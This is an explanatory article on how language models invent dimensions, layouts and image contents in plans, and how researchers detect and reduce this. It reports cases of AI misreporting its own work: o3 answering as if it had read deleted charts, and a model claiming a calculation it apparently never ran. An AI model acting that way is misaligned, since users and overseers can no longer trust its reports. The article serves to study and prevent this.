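# Invented measurements, layouts and equipment in plans written by language models, and how to detect them

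## What an invented measurement is

People use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to plan things like how to furnish a room, seat an audience or spend four days in a city. These plans depend on facts about a particular place, which the user often leaves out. The model may then supply a width, a position or a piece of equipment that nobody gave it and that it didn't look up. The wording may not distinguish these invented details from the ones the user provided.

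In a constructed example, a user asks for a seating plan for 80 people in the village hall and gives no dimensions. The model replies that the hall is 12 m deep and 8 m wide, and proposes 8 rows of 10 chairs. The layout fits those dimensions. Ten chairs at 0.5 m each take 5.0 m, and 3.0 m of aisles bring the total to the full width of 8.0 m. Eight rows at 0.9 m each take 7.2 m, and 4.5 m of clear floor brings the total to 11.7 m, leaving 0.3 m to spare.

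The model invented the hall in this plan. The plan's coherence is not evidence that the hall is real, because the model wrote both the room and the layout and could fit either one to the other. A user who checks the addition will find no errors.

### Definitions

An *invented detail* is a specific value, position or object that a model presents as fact without support from the request or anything it looked up. It is still invented even if it happens to be right. An invented measurement is an invented detail with a unit, such as the 12 m and the 8 m above.

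A value is *grounded* if a reader can trace it to the user's input, a cited source, a tool's output or a calculation from these. The figure of 80 people is grounded because the user gave it. The 11.7 m is not, although the arithmetic is correct, because a calculated value is only as well grounded as its inputs. The 0.5 m chair and the 0.9 m row are also invented, but they are probably less harmful because chairs vary less than halls do. The 3.0 m of aisles is instead a proposal for how to use the floor, which a planner is free to make.

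A *stated assumption* is a value the model supplies itself and labels as assumed, so the reader can replace it. "I have assumed a hall 12 m by 8 m; please measure yours" contains the same numbers as the reply above but no invented detail.

*Hallucination* is the research literature's broader term for false or unsupported output, though researchers disagree about exactly what it covers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to research on summaries, where it meant anything the source document did not support, even if true. Many later papers use it only for false statements, including OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations,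 combines the two senses and defines a hallucination as output that looks credible but is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context.

Liu and colleagues define hallucination relative to a reference world, which may be a document, a database or the real world. An evaluator first chooses the reference world and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. If the reference world is the user's message, the 12 m given for the hall is unknown, so it does not make the output a hallucination. If the reference world is the real hall, the evaluator cannot judge the figure until somebody measures the hall. The test for an invented detail needs only the request and a record of what the model looked up, so a reader can apply it as soon as the plan arrives.

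### Four errors that look alike

A wrong number can get into a plan in several ways, and each needs a different check. The examples in the table are made up.

| Error | In the hall plan | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A missing value supplied | The user gave no depth; the reply has 12 m | Search the request and the sources for the number |
| An available value misread | The user attached a drawing marked 14.2 m; the reply has 12.4 m | Read the drawing again |
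| A derived value miscalculated | The reply has 8 rows at 0.9 m making 8.1 m, where the product is 7.2 m | Redo the sum |
| A measurement reported but never taken | The reply claims a measurement from a satellite image that the model never opened | Look through the log of the tools the model used |

Research on models that describe pictures makes similar distinctions. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark errors in 20,000 texts about images. They used separate labels for inventing something absent from the picture, wrongly describing something present, misreading visible text and miscounting. The labels for invention and misread text correspond to the table's first two rows. There is no label for a faulty calculation or for a measurement that never happened, but captions seldom require calculations or measurements.

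A missing value is easy to overlook because a request can lack more than it seems to. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a problem underspecified when the available information allows several answers. They built 5,251 such problems and tested whether models could tell how much was missing and ask for it. The models noticed that they lacked information but underestimated how much. In logic problems that lacked two facts, they underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. The hall request lacks at least a width and a depth, and probably the positions of the doors as well, so a model that asked only for the width and depth could still put a row of chairs across the fire exit.

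There is some evidence that a model can report work it never did. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. They warn that their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so the missing trace suggests but doesn't prove that the calculation never happened.

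Some bad plans contain none of these errors. If the user gives the hall's true size, the model may get every measurement right and still block the door with chairs. Liu and colleagues call this a planning error, a poor choice of action based on a correct picture of the world, and distinguish it from hallucination.

### Three hard examples

Suppose somebody measures the hall and finds that it is 12 m by 8 m, as the reply said. By OpenAI's wording, the reply contained no hallucination, because nothing in it was false. It still contained an invented detail. That counts as an error even though it was true and harmed nobody, because the person deciding whether to hire 80 chairs can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, but can find out where the number came from. Similarly, OpenAI points out that a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and names a date anyway has a 1-in-365 chance of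 being right. A correct guess would be no reason to trust the next date or hall measurement it gives.

A typical value labelled as typical is a stated assumption, which several sources treat as good conduct. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators not to mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like". Liu and colleagues say an evaluator must not treat "X is likely true" as the claim "X is true". The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, includes a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

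The label has to make clear that the figure is assumed, though. "Village halls are typically 12 m by 8 m" is itself a claim about village halls, and if the model has no source for it, that claim is invented too. "I have assumed 12 m by 8 m" makes no such claim. A plan may also label the hall's size as assumed at the start and, four steps later, refer to "the hall's 12 m depth" as if the user had provided it.

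If a novelist asks a model to describe a village hall for a story and it makes the hall 12 m deep, that depth doesn't count as an invented measurement, because the user asked for fiction and the model has stated nothing as fact about a real place. Later chapters then have to match the story. If the same hall is 20 m deep in chapter nine with no explanation, the model has contradicted its source. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes. A model is given a passage that places Holmes at 221B Baker Street, is asked for his address, and replies that he is fictional and has none. A researcher who studies summaries might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies factual questions might not. A request such as "Plan a seating layout for a village hall" is harder to classify because it could mean any hall or a particular real one. A model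 that cannot tell which should ask or label its numbers as assumptions.

### How a model writes a number

A language model produces text in small pieces called *tokens*. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. At each step, the model takes the request and its reply so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model produced the reply about the hall this way, without a separate step for looking up the hall.

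Numbers go through the same process. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways of cutting them up. Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, use one token per digit, while newer versions of Meta's Llama have a token for every number of up to three digits. With one token per digit, the probability that a model writes "12.40" after "The hall is" is a product:

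P(12.40) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(. | 12) × P(4 | 12.) × P(0 | 12.4)

Each factor is the probability of the next character given the request and the characters before it, so a model can calculate the product even if no hall exists. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) uses the same rule for numbers of fixed length.

A language model can write a measurement to two decimals as easily as it can write a vague phrase. A surveyor needs a better instrument and more care to get the second decimal, but a model needs only another token or two, and "12.40 m" may well take no more tokens than "roughly twelve metres or so". Readers who have learned to take decimals as a sign of measuring will wrongly conclude that an invented figure was measured.

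A model can also give one number a high probability when no fact makes that number right. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked small Qwen models for a number between 1 and 30, where any answer in the range is correct. Counting only those thirty answers, one model put 79% of the probability on 17, and a larger one split it almost evenly between 15 and 17. In one selected case, the researchers raised a single internal value just before the answer, and the reply changed from 17 to 15. So a high probability on "12" after "The hall is" could reflect the model's tendency to produce that number rather than any information about the hall.

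A language model can have a rough plan for a number before it writes the first digit. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave an older model, Llama-2-7B, series of numbers to continue, and trained small networks to read its internal state before it wrote anything. The networks predicted the order of magnitude of the next number correctly more than 90% of the time. They also predicted how widely the model's answers would vary over repeated attempts. The model was forecasting from real input, so the result may not carry over to a hall it knows nothing about. If it does, the model's internal state may represent a wide range of possible depths for the hall even though the plan gives only one.

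Invented numbers can also be round, like the 12 and the 8, so you can't tell where a number came from by whether it is round or has decimals. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice from language models, found that 89% to 100% of the percentages the models allotted were multiples of 5, though nobody had asked for round figures.

A model that generates text token by token can still produce "You have not given the hall's dimensions" instead of inventing them, and models sometimes do. They often guess partly because training and testing reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

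### Why plans raise the stakes

Counting the rows in a plan requires a depth, and a planning template may well have a field for it. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how form fields affect whether models invent answers. Usman showed thirteen models a social-media post with its counts of likes and replies, but none of the replies themselves, and asked how people had reacted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in a form with a required sentiment field. It never did so when the form allowed "insufficient evidence", but all nine of the smaller open models mostly invented an answer even with that option. Usman worked alone and studied sentiment rather than dimensions, so the results need repeating on dimensions. Still, a field headed "Depth (m)" leaves as little room for doubt as the required sentiment field.

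Once a number is in the text, later steps use it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that was asked for the total cost of 14 items without being given a price, and correctly replied that the total couldn't be worked out. When the question included a made-up price of $3, the model answered $42 without comment. In the hall plan, the false number comes from the model's own earlier sentence instead of the user's question. That sentence is also part of the text the model continues from, and there is little reason to expect the model to check the number more carefully.

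The errors also grow over successive steps, even though every multiplication in the plan is correct. If the hall is 1 m narrower than the reply states, and the model's figures for chairs, aisles and clear floor stay the same, each row holds 8 chairs instead of 10 and the plan loses 16 seats. If the hall is also 2 m shorter, only 6 rows fit, which leaves 48 seats for 80 people.

People act on the measurements in a plan, whereas they may never read an invented date in an essay. They order the carpet, cut the shelf or book the hotel that is supposed to be a short walk from the station. In the village, the organisers may have sold all 80 tickets before somebody carries the chairs in and finds that the ninth will not fit.

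## Questions about a drawing that was never attached

Suppose a user asks "How deep is the hall in the attached drawing?" but the upload fails, so the model receives only the question. Any depth it gives is invented rather than misread, and a correct reply has to mention that the drawing is missing. A typical figure is sometimes acceptable when a user requests a seating plan, but it can't answer a question about one particular drawing. Missing attachments are therefore a good case for studying why models guess at all.

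### Two hundred questions without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text as input, about images that were never attached. Their test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that include chest X-rays, licence plates, satellite views and architectural drawings. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers gave no hint that an image was missing. If a question also made sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

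They call an answer a *mirage* if it describes an image the model never received and shows no doubt about it. GPT-5 read each answer and counted it as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. This method may overcount mirages. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave an older OpenAI model the same judging instructions and found that it overcounted mirages compared with human labels. Their test also included wrong images, which probably caused some of the excess.

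The Phantom-0 test used models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time, so the error is common even allowing for some overcounting.

One of the questions was what type of building a floor plan showed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a low-reasoning setting, answered that it was a church and listed the plan's supposed labels: chancel, nave, vestry, sacristy, pulpit, font and lectern. Gemini 3 Pro gave a count of 98 people for a crowd photograph that didn't exist. In response to the same question about a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with anatomical details that were correct for that tissue.

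The wording around the question made a large difference. When the researchers added an instruction ending "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Developers commonly use such instructions because they improve accuracy when there is an image. When there is no image, the instruction seems to act as further evidence that one exists, much as a required form field did in Usman's experiment with missing replies.

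The line "Number of attachments: 1" had a similar effect. The models noticed missing images more often in ordinary chat apps than through the interfaces that programmers use, but with that line added, they failed to notice about as often in both. This is a risk for planning software, which may wrap every request in a fixed template that refers to an attached floor plan, even if the file was lost on the way.

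### Charts removed from a benchmark

OpenAI had already tested its own models on missing images. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it deleted all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. It classed 87% of the answers from o3, an earlier reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI calls an answer deceptive if it misrepresents what the model did or how it reasoned, which would include reporting a value from a chart the model was never given.

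The company had trained GPT-5 against this error by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including requests with important content deleted, and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. This training probably accounts for much of the drop from 87% to 9%, but it may not account for all of it, because the two models differ in other ways.

It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond charts. GPT-5 was also among the models that averaged more than 60% on Phantom-0. The figures don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different questions and different definitions of a bad answer, and the models may have done different amounts of reasoning. But 9% is not a general rate for missing images. OpenAI also reports results on AbstentionBench, which includes underspecified and unanswerable questions. GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where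 it should have, compared with 44% for o3. A seating request without dimensions is more like those questions than like a missing chart, so a model that reliably reports a lost attachment may still invent the hall's dimensions.

Newer models still answer questions about unusable images. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 as well as some much smaller and older ones. Each question was paired with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The models answered despite an unusable image in 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases. Since three-quarters of the cases had an unusable image, they did so in 76% to 100% of the cases where this error was possible.

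### The reward for guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace much of this behaviour to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Their proposed remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold *t* and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

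expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is zero when *p* equals *t*, so answering is better than abstaining only if the model's confidence is above the threshold. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) A model guessing at random among five options has a 0.2 chance of being right, so its expected score is 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, and it should abstain and score zero. At a confidence of 0.8, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

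Under ordinary marking, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model can score more by guessing about a missing image than by declining to answer. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the 1,042 multiple-choice questions of MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, without the images. It got 456 right, or 44%. A model that declined every question would have scored zero, and a developer comparing the two by their scores would prefer the one that guessed. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the guesses would have scored 456 − 586 × 3 = −1,302, assuming that the remaining 586 answers were all wrong rather than refusals.

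This arithmetic shows that guessing is rewarded, but not that the reward caused models to guess. The best evidence that it did comes from GPT-5, which invented far fewer answers when OpenAI rewarded it for admitting that something was missing.

Seating plans have no answer key, so a grader has to judge the whole reply, which may also favour invention. WildBench, the tenth benchmark, uses a language model to grade replies on a scale of 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues note that under its instructions an "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A complete layout based on invented dimensions could outscore a one-line reply that the dimensions are missing, especially if the grader doesn't check where the 12 m came from.

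### Rare facts and facts nobody supplied

Kalai and colleagues also argue that models would make errors even without these scoring rules. Their argument concerns *pretraining*, when a model learns the patterns of language from a very large collection of text, before developers train it to behave as an assistant.

The argument applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, but a less famous person's may appear only once, in an obituary. The *singleton rate* is the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Under some simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate on such facts after pretraining is at least roughly the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

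The singleton rate helps estimate how many facts the model has never seen. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, 20 of them of species that appear in the notebook only once. Using a method due to Alan Turing, we can estimate that the chance of the next bird being a species not yet recorded is about 20%. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many more probably don't appear at all. The theory is therefore partly about facts missing from the training text, and it might seem to cover the depth of a hall that nobody has given.

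The theory applies only if the question has a fixed answer. A larger collection of text could include a missing birthday, but no amount of text could settle what type of building "this floor plan" shows, because the answer depends on which plan the user meant to attach. The same is true of the depth of "the village hall" when the user hasn't said which village. If the user names the village, the hall's depth becomes an ordinary rare fact, perhaps published on one page of the parish website, and the theory applies to it.

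A model that gets a rare birthday wrong may have no way to tell the right date from the other 364, but when an attachment is missing, the input contains everything the model needs to reply correctly that no drawing arrived. Ignorance of the building can explain why the model doesn't say "a school", but not why it says "a church" instead of reporting the missing drawing. The theory of rare facts can't account for this invented answer. The scoring argument still can, because it needs only some chance that a guess earns a point. Kalai and colleagues also mention that models make errors on requests unlike those in their training data, and a question about an absent image may well be such a request.

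### Filling in the likeliest image

Ahmed and colleagues develop that last possibility. A vision-language model normally trains on questions paired with the images they are about. Training raises the probability of the correct answer given the question and the image, but a model can often do well while ignoring the image. The average penalty for ignoring it equals the conditional mutual information, which is the amount of information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. If the question gives the answer away, that quantity is zero, and a model that ignores images does as well as one that uses them.

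Many questions reveal a lot about their answers. In the data Ahmed and colleagues used, at least one of five commercial models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 question-and-answer pairs from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions it hadn't seen, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%, using only patterns it had learned from the text.

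The ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images. The training process therefore never penalises any response to one, and nothing in it teaches the model to say that an image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model handles the gap by *imputation*, which means filling in a missing value with a likely one. It answers as if it had averaged over the images that usually accompany such a question:

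P(answer | question, no image) = sum over images of P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

Suppose that 60% of the labelled floor plans a model associates with a question are of churches, 30% are of schools and 10% are of hospitals. If the model would identify each plan correctly when it was attached, it will answer "church" about 60% of the time when no plan is attached. If nearly all the plans were of churches, it would almost always answer "church". It would then describe a nave and a font, because church plans have them.

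The mathematics shows only that ordinary training doesn't determine how a model responds to a missing image. The averaging is an assumption about how the model fills the gap, and the evidence for it is indirect. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from X-rays, brain scans, heart traces, tissue slides and photographs of moles without attaching any of them, and repeated each request 200 times. The answers spread over many diagnoses, and more named a disease than reported normal findings. That fits the imputation account, since the medical images people collect and publish tend to show something wrong. But the prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have suggested a disease.

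GPT-5.1 scored higher on three benchmarks when the researchers left out the images without saying so than when they told it that the image was missing and that it should guess. A model that only picked the most probable answer from the question shouldn't lose accuracy when told to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses different cues when it behaves as though an image exists. It might do this by imputing an image, but they didn't examine the model's internal computation and describe their account of the mechanism as an inference.

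Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, examined the internals of two open models and propose that mirages have two causes. The model may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there, or it may answer from the wording of the question without representing an image. The imputation formula could describe the answers in both cases, but the model would fill in an image only in the first.

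Ben-Levi and colleagues use *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. They labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer with and without the image, then tested whether a probe could recognise such answers from the model's internal state while the image was present. In their most carefully matched comparison, simple probes were right 57% to 75% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The probes did best on a radiology benchmark whose questions reveal little about their answers. The researchers think the difference between benchmarks suggests two causes, but they call this a hypothesis that only experiments altering the internal state could confirm.

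The probe's accuracy rose to between 71% and 97% when its input was the difference between the model's internal states with and without the image. But the labels also came from comparing those two conditions, so a probe that detected only whether the two answers were nearly the same, and nothing about imaginary images, would still score well. The higher figures are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

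### Weak signals to abstain

Studies of text-only models are closer to the village hall case, where the missing information would not have been in a picture. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten fairly small models from five families. Some of their questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some needed a document that they had removed.

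From the scores that a model gives to the possible first tokens of its reply, the researchers took the highest among those that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and the highest among all the others. They defined:

commit-abstain margin = best score for answering − best score for abstaining

A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases, so it nearly always shows the decision before the reply begins.

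The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models' internal states carried information about whether an answer was possible, but the models often guessed anyway. The margin favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find out why that sign often had too little effect, Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into contributions from the models' internal components. About 5% of the components in a typical model had the most influence on the decision. Those that pushed towards answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the result. When the researchers multiplied the output of the answering components by 10, needless abstentions almost disappeared. Multiplying that of the abstaining components by as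 much as 1,000 still left many unsupported answers.

When the components that favoured answering were switched off, 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way, although the change should have made the models abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A developer therefore could not simply turn them down to make a model answer less often.

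These findings describe how a model comes to guess instead of abstaining, while the scoring argument is about why training would produce such a model. The two are compatible, since weak abstaining components are roughly what one would expect if training rarely rewarded abstention. However, Nguyen and colleagues didn't trace how the components developed.

The researchers also trained a small classifier to decide from these components' contributions whether the model should answer. It was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin, and it reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% of answerable questions to 12.7%. It also improved decisions on two benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. A developer with access to a model's internal state could use such a classifier to catch an invented depth before the user sees it. Chatbot users don't have that access, so they need a check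 that works without it.

### Removing the drawing on purpose

A user who suspects that a model isn't reading a drawing can ask the same question in a new conversation without the drawing. If the model reports a depth of 12 m both with and without the drawing, there is no reason to think that the first figure came from the drawing. If it instead replies that there is no attachment, the drawing probably affected the first answer, although the model may still have misread it. Asadi and colleagues recommend the same comparison for software that passes images between several models.

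The wording should stay the same in both conversations. GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told to guess, which suggests that telling the model the drawing is missing changes the test.

The test is weaker when the value is common. Some halls are 12 m deep, so a model that guesses 12 m without a drawing could also read 12 m correctly from one. Attaching a drawing of a different hall can show whether the model uses the drawings. If one is marked 14.2 m and the other 9.6 m, and the model reports 12 m for both, it isn't using either.

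Asking the model to describe the drawing doesn't work as well. Gemini's list of church labels shows that a model can write a detailed description without a drawing. The description helps only if someone compares it with the original, and that person could read the depth directly from the original.

Researchers can run the removal test on a whole benchmark. Asadi and colleagues did this with three benchmarks, deleting every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left only 23% to 26% of the questions. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, down from 61.5% on the full set. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, which suggests that the procedure is somewhat too harsh. It removes questions that a model got right by luck but could also have answered from the image, so the remaining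 ones are unusually hard. The researchers warn against treating the lower figures as absolute measures of visual ability.

Software can also check the input before it releases an answer. Ordinary code can detect a missing file by counting the attachments. Black and mismatched images are harder to detect. Miah and colleagues used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to compare the question with small patches of the image. When the image and question match, the similarity between the question and the best-matching patches usually increases in the later layers of CLIP.

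On its own, this check reduced wrongly accepted inputs to 7.5% of all cases, or 10% of the unusable images. Combining it with other signals, including the model's own assessment of the image, reduced them to between 5.9% and 7.2% of all cases. The full check added about 6% to the running time. A plan of the wrong hall would probably be among the harder inputs to catch, because it matches the words "floor plan" as well as the right plan does.

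### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trained the model to answer a question when shown the correct image and to decline when shown a black image, a wrong image of the same kind or a wrong image of a different kind. Each training question appeared once with each of the four images. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, after training on different sets of examples. The three middle columns give the percentage of answers that the judge counted as mirages, and the last gives the percentage of correct images for which the model wrongly declined.

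| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Correct and black images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| All four kinds | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

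Extra training on correct images made the model answer every question about a black image. This supports the part of the imputation account that attributes the error to the training data, because the model got worse after more training in which every question came with a relevant image. Adding black images to the training fixed that error, but the model still accepted more than 90% of the wrong images, so it had learned to recognise black images without learning to check whether an image supported the question.

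General training in refusal didn't help either. After the model was trained to decline unanswerable questions about correct images, it still produced mirages for most black or wrong images. A developer who wants a model to detect that a hall's depth is missing may therefore need to train it on requests with missing dimensions, because training on missing attachments may not be enough. This extrapolates from pictures to text, but GPT-5's modest gain on AbstentionBench is consistent with it.

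The method worked on all ten of the models that Ahmed and colleagues tried when they added a training stage that taught the model to match questions to images. Before training, the models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of unusable images, and afterwards for 3% to 18%. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 38.0% to 5.2%. Wrong images of the same kind as the correct one remained the hardest for every model. Across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average rate for these images was still 24.4%, compared with 0.4% for black images. In a planning tool, the equivalent would be attaching last year's drawing, or a drawing of the hall in the next village.

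The training also caused needless refusals. In those four runs, the model declined an average of 14.8% of questions that came with the correct image, up from 2.6% before training, and individual runs ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, reduced mirages to 2.9% but declined 44.3% of questions that came with the correct image.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often drawings go missing. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests arrive with a black image in place of the drawing, and the other 990 have the right one. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the training would prevent about 7 invented answers and add about 121 needless refusals, or roughly 16 for each invented answer prevented. A user who had already attached the right drawing may gain nothing by attaching it again. If half the requests had a black image, the training would prevent about 368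 invented answers per 1,000 requests and add about 61 needless refusals.

Instructions in the prompt caused more needless refusals. When Ahmed and colleagues told the untrained model to abstain if the image didn't support an answer, mirages fell to 7.0%, but the model also refused to answer for 38.0% of the correct images. When they made it first classify whether the image was relevant, mirages fell to 0.8%, but needless refusals rose to 71.4%.

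Developers can adjust how often the model refuses after training by lowering the score of the token that begins a refusal. In one run, this reduced needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, while the model still produced mirages for only 10.3% of the unusable images. A planning service that rarely loses an attachment could choose a setting with few refusals, while one that handles many poor scans might need one with more. The trained model also declined more often as the correct image became blurrier. Declining is right for a floor plan with illegible dimensions, but a user who only wants to know how many doors the hall has would also get a refusal.

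## Furnished rooms generated without any data

A model that gives the depth of a hall without a drawing relies on its *prior*, which is what it treats as likely before it has any evidence about the case. One way to study a model's prior for rooms is to have it generate hundreds of rooms and compare them with real ones. Miura (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, did this with two models whose trained parameters are public, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B.

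Miura wanted to find out whether a robot looking for a chair in an unfamiliar room could use generated rooms to decide where to look first. The prompts asked for a type of room rather than a particular one, so the models made no error by inventing rooms. But if someone asks for a plan for their own office without giving its size, the model can draw on the same prior and may present a generated room as that office.

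### Two hundred rooms of each type

Each model generated 200 layouts per room type for each of three prompts. The basic prompt asked for the whole layout at once and let the model choose the room's width and depth. The other two asked for the objects one at a time, one as the model walked through the room and the other as it walked clockwise along the walls. For each object, the model gave the coordinates of its centre in metres, its footprint (the width and depth of the floor it occupies) and the wall it touched, if any.

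The real rooms came from ScanNet and CubiCasa5K. ScanNet contains 3D scans of interiors, and Miura used 880 of its bathrooms, bedrooms, offices and living rooms, counting only objects that stand on the floor. CubiCasa5K, which contains floor plans of Finnish homes, supplied 2,848 kitchens and 4,258 bathrooms, with fixtures such as sinks, stoves and baths.

### Plausible contents, unrealistic positions

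The generated rooms contained roughly the right objects. Miura ranked objects by how often they appeared in each type of room and compared the rankings for generated and real rooms. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.75 for Qwen and 0.67 for Gemma. It fell to about zero when Miura compared generated rooms of one type with real rooms of other types, so the models weren't listing the same common furniture everywhere.

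Both models also generated larger rooms for the room types that are larger in reality. The correlation between generated and real median floor areas was 0.86, though it is only descriptive because it covers just four room types. Qwen's typical room was too big for all four.

The dimensions of individual generated rooms varied much less than those of real rooms. In 200 rooms of one type, Gemma used only 7 to 18 different pairs of width and depth, and the most common pair accounted for 48% to 68% of the rooms. Qwen used 49 to 58 pairs, while the real rooms had 95 to 240 per type. So if many people asked Gemma for a furnished office without giving its size, about half to two-thirds could get the same width and depth.

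The positions of the furniture were less realistic. Miura counted an object as near a wall if the gap was at most 0.15 m, but a raw count would mislead, because a large object in a small room is near a wall wherever it stands. The measure therefore subtracts the chance that the object would be near a wall if its centre could be anywhere in the room:

expected chance = 1 − (1 − (w + 0.30)/W) × (1 − (d + 0.30)/D)

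Here *w* and *d* are the object's width and depth, and *W* and *D* are the room's. A sofa 1.7 m by 0.7 m in a room 5 m by 4 m has an expected chance of 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55. If 65% of such sofas stood near a wall, the excess would be +0.10. The table gives the excess for all objects in each type of room with the basic prompt.

| | Bathrooms | Bedrooms | Offices | Living rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
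| Real rooms | +0.146 | +0.092 | −0.018 | −0.163 |
| Qwen | −0.121 | −0.093 | −0.113 | −0.119 |
| Gemma | −0.035 | −0.190 | +0.023 | −0.185 |

In real homes, the contents of a bathroom stand closer to the walls than those of a living room. Qwen placed furniture at about the same distance from the walls in all four room types, and a statistical test detected no difference between them. Gemma's distances varied between room types nearly as much as the real ones, but the order of the room types from smallest to largest distance was unrelated to the real order. On a scale from 0 (the model ignores the differences between real room types) to 1 (it fully reproduces them), Qwen scored 0.029 and Gemma 0.227.

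The figures for real rooms are also imperfect, because many ScanNet scans are incomplete. Only 7% of the living rooms had a wall scanned along at least half of every side, so what looks like a wall in the data may be the edge of the scan. When Miura kept only the 153 best-scanned rooms, the scores rose slightly, to 0.062 and 0.340, and the conclusion stayed the same.

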